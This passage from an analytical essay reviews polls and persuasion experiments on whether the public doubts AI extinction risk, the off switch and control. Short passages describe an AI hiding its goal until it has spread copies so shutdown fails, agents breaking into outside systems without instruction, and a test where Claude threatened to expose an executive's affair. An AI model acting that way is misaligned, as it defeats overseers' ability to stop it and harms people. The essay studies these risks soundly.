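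More recent results point the same way, but they measure other kinds of trust. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports 27 percent trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, from a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup. The match with the 2023 figure is a coincidence. A bank could use a chatbot irresponsibly, by rejecting loans unfairly, without losing control of it.

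Distrust of developers is also different from the belief that control will fail. A person may think that OpenAI would be careless but that the government would step in and switch the system off. Another may trust the developers' character completely and still doubt that they can control AI. Someone who distrusts developers has one less reason to feel safe, but may still rely on regulators, the off switch or the belief that AI will never be clever enough to cause trouble.

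On 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely US voters whether they agreed with three statements about control of AI. The institute calls its research independent, although its report gives the case for regulation more space than the case against it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a related question from an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Respondents overwhelmingly supported human control, but most of the questions can't be used to tell which respondents think control will be easy.

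| Statement | Result | Would someone who is sure that people can always switch AI off agree? |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest AI systems need an off switch that is sure to work | 86% agree, 6% disagree | Yes |
| Before a company builds AI that is smarter than people, it should have to show that it can control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree | Probably, since they would expect companies to manage it |
| It is important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control | About 80% say "extremely" or "very" | Quite possibly |
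| The risk of losing control as AI grows more powerful is serious, and Congress should ensure that somebody addresses it | 84% agree, 7% disagree | No, if they read it carefully |

The off-switch result is the easiest to misunderstand. People who think a switch would always work and people who fear that no switch would work will both want one. The result shows that hardly anyone wants machines that people can't stop, which was already fairly clear. To learn what skeptics believe, a pollster would have to ask whether people *could* switch off a powerful AI that had begun to do serious harm.

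The statement about Congress is more useful, because a confident skeptic should reject its first half. The responses suggest that very few voters dismiss the danger of losing control, but they probably understate the number. The statement combines a belief about the risk with a demand for action, so people who support the demand may agree even if they doubt the risk. Others may agree because it is the easier answer. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 37 percent said AI was unlikely to become too advanced to control. The wording and samples differed, but the real share of people who feel safe on this point is probably well above 7 percent.

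The most informative item in the institute's poll asked voters to choose between mandatory safety standards, including guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. They preferred the standards by 66 percent to 21. Someone who thought that nobody could control such systems should prefer the ban. Since 84 percent of the same voters agreed with the statement about Congress, at least half of the sample called the loss of control a serious risk and also chose the standards over a ban.

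So the public may accept one version of the uncontrollability step and doubt another. Many people seem to think that we will lose control of AI if companies do as they like. Far fewer may think that we would lose control even if governments and companies tried hard to keep it. The argument for catastrophe needs only the first version if nobody acts in time, but skeptics who expect sensible rules will see no reason to worry. Two of the people who disagreed with the CAIS statement in 2023 said almost exactly this. (Some voters may also have chosen the standards because they dislike bans or want the benefits of AI.)

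### Whether pulling the plug would work

Computers need electricity, and people own the power stations. Skeptics who think people could unplug a dangerous AI can add that cutting the power is only the last of several defenses. The AI Policy Institute describes three levels at which people can intervene. They can restrict access to the specialized hardware that advanced AI needs, limit or withdraw a model already in use, and cut off a data center's power and network. An AI would have to get past all of these while depending on people for repairs and fuel. It seems reasonable to expect at least one of them to work.

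The usual reply is that someone must first decide to pull the plug. Suppose a company has a 90 percent chance of noticing that its system is dangerous, a 90 percent chance of agreeing to shut it down in time, and a 95 percent chance of reaching every copy. The shutdown then succeeds 77 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95). A person who thinks only about pulling the plug considers only the last step, with its 95 percent chance. Managers may find the decision hard, because the system might be running a hospital's records or earning most of the company's income, and the evidence that it is dangerous might be unclear.

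The skeptic can use the same arithmetic to argue that if each of the three levels had an independent 77 percent chance of stopping the system, all three would fail only about 1 percent of the time. But the levels wouldn't be independent, because nobody will use any of the defenses if nobody notices the danger. A 10 percent chance of not noticing therefore makes the total risk of failure at least 10 percent.

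This suggests that the disagreement about control is largely about detection. An AI that openly refused to shut down would probably lose, at least in the next few years. An AI that seemed helpful until it had copies in many places would be much more dangerous, but it would need a hidden goal to behave that way. Someone who doubts that AI could be misaligned will therefore also doubt that a shutdown could fail, and may express both doubts by saying that we can always unplug it.

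### Opinion before and after July 2026

During tests in 2026, AI agents entered outside computer systems without anyone telling them to. The incidents became national news, and explanations for a general audience had appeared by September, such as PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026).

The incidents are direct evidence against the most literal version of "it only does what it is programmed to do", since no programmer wrote down the steps. A skeptic can still say that the agents were only working on the tasks they had been given, but a skeptic who says this gives up the objection to the misalignment step. That step predicts that an AI will carry out instructions in ways nobody wanted, as when an agent breaks into another company's computer to complete an assignment.

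*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, gives a good picture of opinion just before the news. The center surveyed about 1,300 US adults in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 people took part both times. In the first survey, 41.9 percent expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 39.5 percent in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI hardly changed either. But opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose by 12 points, so at least one attitude toward AI was already changing before most of the coverage.

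Polls from the following months found a lot of worry. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) describes a September Politico poll in which about two thirds of respondents saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 22 percent saw a very small chance or none.

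These results don't show that the incidents changed anyone's mind. The Rutgers comparison covers almost two years, during which many more workplaces and classrooms also began using AI. The Politico figure is higher than the 53 percent who called destruction likely in the Yahoo/YouGov poll eleven months earlier, but a "moderate chance" is much easier to accept than "likely". There was also other AI news in September. According to Landymore, an Anthropic researcher had just resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and the company's chief executive had called for slower development.

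Questions about the importance of control would have been a poor way to detect an effect in any case. In June, 86 percent of voters already wanted a guaranteed off switch, so even alarming events over the summer could not have raised that figure by much. Answers can shift more on questions that divide skeptics from worried people.

Even a real effect might be hard to see in a national poll. Most people in Engagious' August focus groups had not heard of the incident they discussed. If a third of adults followed the news and 15 percent of them changed their minds about whether AI could escape control, the national figure would move by 5 points, about the smallest change the Annenberg surveys can reliably detect. The center could learn more by surveying the same people again, asking which incidents they had heard of, and comparing how answers had changed since June among those who had heard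 of an incident and those who had not.

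## Accepting the danger but not the extinction or the priority

Some people accept most of the argument, including that AI will escape human control, but don't think this would mean extinction. Others expect extinction but don't think the risk deserves priority, and may still vote on the price of food. "Other priorities" and "not extinction" were the two most common themes among people who disagreed with the CAIS statement in 2023, but few of them explained how much of the argument they accepted.

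### A disaster that people survive

If AI killed 99 percent of humanity, about 80 million people would still be alive. Someone who expected that could truthfully tell a pollster that AI won't cause human extinction. A survey that defines skeptics by that answer would group this person with people who think AI is harmless.

There are decent reasons to expect survivors. People live on every continent, many of them far from anything an AI would want. An AI that had seized the factories and power stations would need to stop anyone who could take them back, but might gain nothing by hunting down everyone else. The usual reply is that people could die out as a side effect if the AI kept covering farmland with machinery, just as many animal species died out when people cleared forests. That reply assumes the AI would keep taking land and energy without limit, and a skeptic can accept a takeover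 while doubting that.

Polls suggest that many people expect serious harm but not the end of humanity. In the Bryson Gillette poll of October 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI will significantly harm humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll that month, 20 percent thought it very likely that AI will destroy humanity. Part of the 30-point gap must come from the safeguards condition, which only Bryson Gillette included.

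People may also expect survivors because of the kind of disaster they imagine. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 percent of US adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. A criminal or a general who uses AI as a weapon usually wants to survive, which is a reason to expect some limit to the damage. An AI with its own aims might not need any people. So some people who say "not extinction" may be rejecting goal-directedness or misalignment, because they can imagine only disasters that people cause on purpose.

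### AI among the causes of extinction

In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 US adult citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list of eleven. "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth, with 16 percent. The table compares some of these results with an April 2023 YouGov poll that asked how concerned people were about each cause.

| Cause of extinction | Chose it as one of the most likely (2025) | At least somewhat concerned (2023) |
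|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 66% |
| Climate change | 34% | 52% |
| A pandemic | 26% | 53% |
| An asteroid | 22% | 37% |
| AI | 16% | 46% |
| An alien invasion | 2% | 25% |

The two years between the polls don't explain AI's low figure in 2025. In June 2025, YouGov (2025) repeated the question about concern, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Two months later, only 16 percent chose AI as a leading cause of human extinction.

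More people were concerned about AI than about asteroids, yet more chose asteroids than AI as a likely cause of extinction. This may be because people know an asteroid helped kill the dinosaurs, so they can easily picture one killing everybody, even if they don't expect it soon. They may see AI as a close and worrying threat but struggle to picture how it would kill the last few million people.

The limit of three choices probably also kept some respondents from naming AI, though many could have added it. The 90 percent who named at least one cause could have made 270 choices per 100 respondents, and they made about 208. Each of them could leave at most two choices unused, so at least 31 percent of respondents left one or more unused.

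The 84 percent who did not choose AI aren't all skeptics, because the question asked only which causes were the most likely. Someone who gives AI a 10 percent chance of ending humanity, and gives three other causes 15 percent each, would leave AI out. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could still choose AI as the most likely cause. Sixty-two percent of all respondents expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, so at least 46 percent expected this harm but did not name AI as a leading cause of extinction.

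### What changed when YouGov rewrote its question

The 2023 figure of 46 percent comes from YouGov's second attempt at the question. Earlier that month, YouGov had asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned. After feedback on social media and in the press, it changed the poll so that people didn't have to assume AI could end humanity. The new version listed AI among nine possible causes, first asked how likely each was, and let people answer "impossible". YouGov did not ask those who called extinction by AI impossible how concerned they were about it.

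The total was 46 percent again despite these changes. Only 10 percent chose the new option, that extinction from AI is impossible. The remaining 44 percent either weren't concerned but didn't rule it out, or weren't sure. Most people who aren't worried about extinction therefore seem to think it improbable or not worth worrying about, rather than impossible.

The task pollsters give people matters much more than these details of wording. AI came fifth of the nine causes when people rated their concern, but near the bottom when they rated likelihood. Even so, 44 percent called it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. That figure should be discounted because 25 percent said the same of an alien invasion in the same poll, so for many respondents "somewhat likely" can't have meant much more than "possible". When people had to choose the most likely causes in 2025, the share choosing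 aliens fell to 2 percent.

Naming a particular cause also seems to make people more concerned. YouGov found that 43 percent were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 46 percent were concerned about AI ending it and 66 percent about nuclear weapons ending it. That is illogical, because the general question covers every cause. YouGov calls it an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific event seems more probable than a broader one that includes it. A YouGov poll of 2,177 citizens in early 2026 fits the pattern. In that poll, 41 percent were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, a category that would include AI, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses.

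If a concrete cause makes extinction easier to believe in, a concrete account of *how* AI would cause it might do the same. The CAIS statement gives no such account, and some of the people who replied in 2023 that AI wouldn't wipe us out may have said so for that reason.

### Likely, but not a top issue

The clearest evidence about priority comes from a poll of 3,008 registered US voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6 percent listed AI as one of their top two issues. Twenty-five percent said extinction was likely but did not list AI as a top issue.

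A voter who lists the cost of living and health care has used up both choices and may still be frightened of AI, so "don't care" is too strong. But AI ranks well below those issues for most people. Gizmodo describes another 2026 poll in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen in importance more than any other.

About 7 percent of the voters who called extinction likely listed AI (2 of 27 percentage points), compared with about 5 percent of the other voters (4 of 73). Because of rounding, the first figure could be anywhere from 4 to 11 percent. Even at 11 percent, about nine in ten voters who call human extinction from AI likely put two other issues first.

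Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. In their poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. Jain expects opinion to move quickly once the harm is real. He compares it to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until *Roe* was overturned. This would also explain the low ranking among people who sincerely expect extinction, since nobody has experienced anything like it.

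Timing could be another reason, since a voter who expects extinction centuries from now can sensibly care more about this year's rent. Fatalism would have the same effect, because someone who is sure no politician can stop AI has no reason to vote on the issue.

People who rank AI low as an issue may still want something done about it. Most people want bridges inspected, though hardly anyone would list inspections as a top issue. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. People can hold that view and agree with the CAIS statement without thinking about AI when they vote.

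Support is lower for more drastic measures. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that in the Politico poll from the same month, 63 percent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but 48 percent wanted to pause development, while 31 percent wanted to continue because of the benefits. So at least 15 percent saw that risk but did not choose a pause. Some of them must have thought that the benefits were worth the risk, or that a pause wouldn't work.

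### What moves people to act

Campaigners have directly tested whether the threat of extinction motivates people. On 20 and 21 October 2025, researchers from the Seismic Foundation and two other organizations surveyed 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling as reasons to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

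This method is called maximum difference scaling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the whole sample, and it scored well if people picked it as most compelling much more often than as least compelling. A score of zero means the two were about equally common. Jobs came first, and children also did well. Existential risk had the lowest score of the six themes. It came fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the claim in the paper's summary that it was lowest "across all demographics" is slightly exaggerated.

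The result doesn't show that people disbelieve in the risk. They had to rank the messages, so one theme had to come last even if all six would get people to sign petitions. Someone certain that AI will end humanity might still choose the message about children, because a petition could plausibly get chatbots out of schools but not stop a superintelligence. Someone who thinks the idea of extinction is ridiculous would also mark the extinction message as least compelling, so the score can't distinguish the two.

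Disbelief is probably only part of the reason the messages about jobs did so much better. The paper reports that around 60 percent of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, which is close to the 57 percent in the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey who were concerned about its effect on jobs. The researchers' explanation is that extinction is remote from everyday experience. By contrast, they argue, campaigns against nuclear weapons succeeded partly because millions of people remembered bombed cities. Those memories may also help explain why nuclear war tops YouGov's list.

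The researchers have an interest in the result, because they want to build public pressure for AI regulation, and they wrote the messages themselves. Their paper advises campaigners to lead with jobs and children, the themes that did best. But they also consider extinction a real danger and have no obvious wish to make it look unconvincing. A bigger problem is that each theme had only three messages. One first-person line about an AI therapist did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health, and without it that theme would have scored about zero. An unusually good or bad message about extinction could also have skewed that theme's average. The paper also acknowledges that there is no direct experimental evidence for its psychological explanations.

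### Whether one fear crowds out another

Some people who put other problems first go further and claim that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

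The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both studies that measured this. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The strongest evidence of a reduction came from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the large number of hypotheses tested. In the third and largest study, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

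So a few headlines about extinction probably don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. But participants rated each danger separately, while a government with one team of AI experts has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes this point, counting the experiments as evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

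One version of the distraction claim holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT brought in the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did cause the hype, more investment in AI would not necessarily make anyone neglect its present harms.

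### A disguised doubt or a separate judgment

A skeptic who says that other things matter more may be politely saying that the danger isn't real. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* contains both ideas. As *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) recounts, the editors urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, which is a claim about priority. But they also contrasted talk of existential risks with serious discussion of "actual risks", which implies that the danger from a future AI isn't real. If it isn't, there is little to weigh against today's risks, and the real disagreement is about the earlier steps of the argument. *Big Bang, Low Bar* asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, but that question can only persuade someone who accepts that both are real.

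A follow-up question could separate the two. Suppose two respondents, Daniel and Priya, both say that climate change matters more than AI. A pollster asks which they would put first if they learned that AI had a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within 20 years. Daniel says he would put AI first. He had ranked it lower because he doubted one of the steps, so evidence about that step could change his ranking. Priya would still put climate change first, because governments know how to cut emissions and she thinks nobody knows how to make AI safe. Progress in safety research might change her ranking, but more evidence of danger would not.

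No survey has asked this question, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Hoes and Gilardi found that people rated existential risks as less likely than present harms but about equal in impact. That suggests Daniel's position is common, since people seem to put present harms first because they are more probable. But the question about likelihood covered only the next ten years, so the lower rating may reflect timelines. The near-equal impact ratings are also odd if people meant them literally, because extinction would be far worse than biased software, though a ten-point scale leaves little room to express that. In the explanations from 2023, about a fifth of the skeptics who mentioned other priorities also said "not yet", which gives Daniel's position some support.

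The quarter of voters in The Argument's poll look more like Priya, because they called extinction likely and still put two other issues first. But "likely" may have been a casual answer, in which case their low ranking of AI could be a better guide to what they believe than their forecast. Distrust also makes the rankings hard to interpret. The Express Tribune reports that 26 percent of respondents in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warn of human deaths are marketing their products. Someone who thinks so may never have considered the argument's steps, and "other things matter more" would be a natural way to dismiss what sounds like an advertisement.

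These voters also can't tell us much about people who think extinction is unlikely. For them, a low ranking follows from the forecast, without a separate judgment about what matters. A skeptic who gives AI a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe and says that climate change is more urgent has made only one objection. Counting that answer as a rejection of the priority claim hides which step the skeptic rejected to reach such a low estimate.

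## What changes when people are shown the arguments

If someone is a skeptic because they doubt one step, a good argument for that step should raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe more than an equally good argument for another step. For example, an article about failed shutdowns should raise the estimate of someone who doubts only the control step, but an article about how fast AI is improving should not.

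A proper version of this test would ask people about both the step and the conclusion, before and after they read the article. If the article raises a skeptic's rating of the step but not of the conclusion, the stated objection probably wasn't the real source of the skeptic's opinion. People also sometimes change their answers because they forget what they said ten minutes earlier, or because they guess what the researcher is hoping for and go along with it. In the 2016 essay experiment, half of those who read the irrelevant essay still moved toward the AI risk argument. So researchers need a group that reads something irrelevant, and a later survey to see whether any change lasts. No published study of ordinary skeptics seems to have all of these features, but several have some.

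### Ten arguments and one about music

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young showed their ten arguments for AI risk to members of the US public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls with about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the largest. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI is to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the estimate again. Some people read an eleventh, dummy argument, which Grace and Young introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only point was that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

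In the largest poll, 20 percent of people (roughly 100) raised their estimate, 15 percent (roughly 75) lowered it and 65 percent gave the same answer. The ten real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points. Across the polls, the average estimate was 24 percent and the median was 11 percent. If everyone who changed their estimate had picked a direction by tossing a coin, a gap as large as 100 to 75 would still turn up about 7 percent of the time, so the evidence that the arguments had any effect is fairly weak.

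Some of the changes in people's estimates were surely accidental. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more in both directions than people who typed a number or pressed a button, and Grace points out that it is hard to hit the same spot on a slider twice. Someone could go from 31 to 34 percent that way without changing their mind.

In the first poll, Grace and Young printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it, and many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in two later polls, estimates rose overall. The first sample was small, but a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen by chance only about once in 80 tries. A few lines of objections therefore seem to have affected people's estimates at least as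 much as the argument above them. Skeptics outside a survey usually hear the objections too, so polls that present only one side probably overstate an argument's effect on them.

The arguments did not all perform equally.

| Effect on estimates | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Best | People using AI's power for aims that others would hate; AI helping people to invent and obtain dangerous technologies; events moving too fast for people to steer |
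| Middle | AI as a second intelligent species; capable AI agents with goals that conflict with ours; people losing control because AI is more competent |
| Worst | AI systems that nobody understands; the sheer size of AI's effects; competition among many agents; the dummy about music; expert opinion |

This looks like evidence about goal-directedness and misalignment. The three arguments that did best are about human affairs getting out of control, and someone can accept them and still believe that AI only does what it is programmed to do. The three in the middle are about AI as a new and possibly hostile agent.

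This ranking is hard to trust. Only expert opinion and one other argument raised estimates less than the dummy argument, a passage about music. A dummy should rank roughly that low, but it would have landed in the bottom three 27 percent of the time even if all eleven arguments had been equally useless. Each argument also had only about 45 readers. If nine of them (20 percent) raised their estimates, the sampling error is about 12 percentage points either way. Even if we combine the three best arguments and compare them with the middle three, a gap of less than about 10 points could easily be due to chance.

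The ranking is only partly noise, though. The arguments Grace and Young themselves considered weakest (about systems nobody understands, large effects and many agents) came near the bottom.

The dummy is also the best check on whether people raised their estimates to be polite. Grace and Young had told its readers that the argument was about a threat to humanity, so they knew which way it was supposed to move them and could have raised their estimates regardless of what the passage said. Since the dummy ranked near the bottom, politeness probably did not raise the estimates by much. Grace and Young did not contact people again, so we don't know whether the small rise lasted.

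Politeness may have affected how compelling participants said the arguments were. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. The dummy argument ranked third, ahead of eight real ones, though perhaps its readers only meant that it made a good case about music. Either way, calling an argument compelling is a poor sign that it changed a belief. This is also a problem for the message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, where people chose the most compelling reasons to act.

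The argument from expert opinion may have come last because people believed it. Participants read that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, for example 5 percent, but more than half had started with a higher estimate. As a commenter on the AI Impacts post pointed out, someone who began at 20 percent and moved toward the experts would have lowered their estimate.

### Longer presentations of the whole case

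On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares matched the anonymous answers of 89 who completed a survey before and after.

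The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one, from the 40 to 60 percent range to the next. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it.

People who had heard less about the subject changed their answers more.

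| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all. The fall among experts comes from two people.)

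We would expect this pattern if people were learning from the talk, since it contained more new information for newcomers. The groups had begun with similar estimates, so the experts also had room to raise theirs. But newcomers may also be more willing to go along with a confident speaker. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone who had just learned a lot might have decided that they had known little beforehand.

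The study had no control group and no follow-up, and its two authors were the two people on stage. They acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report more concern. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure, but the audience could still tell what the speaker wanted them to think.

The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93 percent agreed with the CAIS statement, so only about six of the 89 did not agree that the risk should be a priority. More people were skeptical about likelihood. Before the talk, 43 percent chose one of the three lowest ranges, which the survey labeled as some form of "unlikely," and 35 percent did so afterward. So the evening probably changed some skeptics' answers, but nobody asked them which part of the case had changed them.

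The Harvard audience became more worried despite hearing objections, while people in Grace and Young's first poll became less worried after reading them. One difference is that Soares could reply to the objections. For this reason, a commenter on the AI Impacts post had suggested following each counterargument with a response. The audiences were so different that the comparison proves little, but it would be easy to test the effect of replies within one survey.

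The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, found a similar average change in ten earlier surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. After an article or a video, the average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Again, there was no control group, and the researchers did not measure how long the effect lasted. On average across the surveys, 40 percent of people listed AI among the likely causes of extinction for the first time or ranked it higher than before. That figure is almost bound to be high, because it ignores anyone who moved AI down the list and because people who have just read or watched something about AI are likely to mention it.

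The best evidence that such material has a real effect comes from Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments, which were much larger and did have a control group. But that group read no headlines, so its members had less chance than the people who read them to guess which answer the researchers might want.

### Texts for different doubts

Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study that comes closer to comparing the steps. Wilson randomly assigned 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, to read one of four short texts and then say whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. He scored the answers from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned).

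| Text | Step it mainly supports | Average score | Much more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story in which people gradually lose control of AI | Misalignment and uncontrollability | 1.88 | 36% |
| Many experts are worried | None in particular | 1.52 | 24% |
| An eight-year-old must hire an adult to run a huge company | Misalignment | 1.36 | 8% |
| AI takes its goals literally and seeks resources to achieve them | Goal-directedness and misalignment | 1.24 | 16% |

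If people mainly struggled with the idea that a machine could pursue goals, the last text should have helped most, but it helped least. However, differences this large would arise about 18 percent of the time even if all four texts worked equally well. The story may also have scored highest because it was longer, or because it was a story. People spent more than four minutes on it on average, compared with about a minute and a half on the text about experts.

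Wilson had expected the text about goals to do better. A common objection among his skeptical friends and relatives was that AI is just a machine without desires, and he found that explaining how a machine can need resources for almost any task often worked. In those conversations he could give the explanation to people who had raised the objection, whereas a random quarter of the pilot's participants read it, some of whom may never have doubted that machines can have goals.

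The study had no control group that read a neutral text and no follow-up. Its question offered three degrees of greater concern and only one of less, which made it easy to please the researcher. 79 percent said they had become more concerned and 2 percent less. When Grace and Young asked people to estimate the risk before and after, only 20 percent raised their estimate. The texts and questions were different, but much of that gap probably comes from asking people to describe their own change of mind. The difference in measurement could also explain why expert opinion ranked second here and last in the AI Impacts polls. Both texts mentioned a 5 percent risk. Someone whose estimate was 20 percent could lower it after reading that and still feel more worried because experts take the matter seriously.

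Only *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* measured belief in several steps of the argument before and after a reading, and its participants were AI experts. They rated nine statements, including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" and "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives". Each then read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were a piece on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's old warning about several new technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth, a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction, was the control.

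None of the passages clearly changed anyone's ratings. However, only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so only a very large effect would have shown up. The study did not follow up with them. The printed comments are more informative. Two readers objected to predictions based on a trend line, and one complained that the text's supporters "extrapolate naively from a graph". They weren't persuaded about timelines because they rejected the evidence, and a more frightening text with the same graph would not have changed their minds.

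### An indirect test of the off switch

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions and found little or no immediate effect. Their study also included a question about switching AI off. Between January and May 2026 they collected 900 responses from US residents without a background in computer science, and they analyzed 815 after excluding people who did poorly on a reading test. Most participants read neutral articles about language models or about recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films. Another 97, chosen at random, read a "Doomsday" packet containing excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news report on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's account of a simulated test in which its model Claude threatened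 to expose an executive's affair.

The Doomsday readers became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, while the other groups moved slightly in the opposite direction. On five-point scales, the Doomsday group's average change differed from that of the other groups by about half a point on both subjects. Lower confidence in testing matters for the misalignment step because skeptics often assume that a company would find a bad goal before selling the system.

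The result on control is less clear because participants rated different statements before and after the reading. The three earlier statements (for example, that AI can influence people's opinions) were much easier to accept than the three later ones, which included the claim that people may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Agreement therefore fell in every group, and the study's test comparing the Doomsday group's answers before and after the reading was inconclusive.

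Comparing the groups with one another gets around the change in questions.

| What people read | Change in agreement about losing control |
|---|---|
| Doomsday packet | −0.14 |
| Articles about language models (two versions) | −0.29 and −0.41 |
| Articles about recommendation systems (two versions) | −0.75 and −0.69 |

Agreement fell least among the Doomsday readers, which suggests that the packet made them more worried about control. But the readers of neutral articles about language models came fairly close to them. One of those articles says that nobody fully understands how the models work, and one of the three statements is that AI may increasingly act in ways nobody fully understands. So a plain description of the technology could raise this score without persuading anyone that an off switch would fail. Hou and colleagues have published the individual answers, so anyone could compare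 the groups on only the statement about turning AI off.

This study has real comparison groups, so it can distinguish a change of belief from the habit of answering differently the second time better than most studies can. It is less able to rule out that people answered to please the researchers, because anyone reading the Doomsday packet could see its point. However, those readers hardly changed their overall answers about whether AI will replace doctors, teachers and other people. If they had only been trying to sound alarmed, they might have changed those answers too. The study did not follow up with participants later.

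### The experiment nobody has published

No randomized study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have answered a single objection, such as "we can just switch it off", for some skeptics but not others. The closest may be the study by Chen and colleagues, in which videos made people more willing to say that language models have intentions. But those videos presented AI as a companion and did not argue that its goals could be dangerous.

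A study of AI skeptics could use a method from research on conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts*, published in November 2026, tests conversations in which a chatbot answers a person's own reasons for believing a theory, and it includes several checks that such a study could copy. Some participants talk to the chatbot about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs, which shows how much answers drift without any argument about the theory. Others learn in advance that the chatbot will try to change their minds. If the conversations work equally well whether or not people know the aim, a wish to please is less likely to explain the change in belief. A third group reads a single tailored message, which shows whether the back-and-forth matters.

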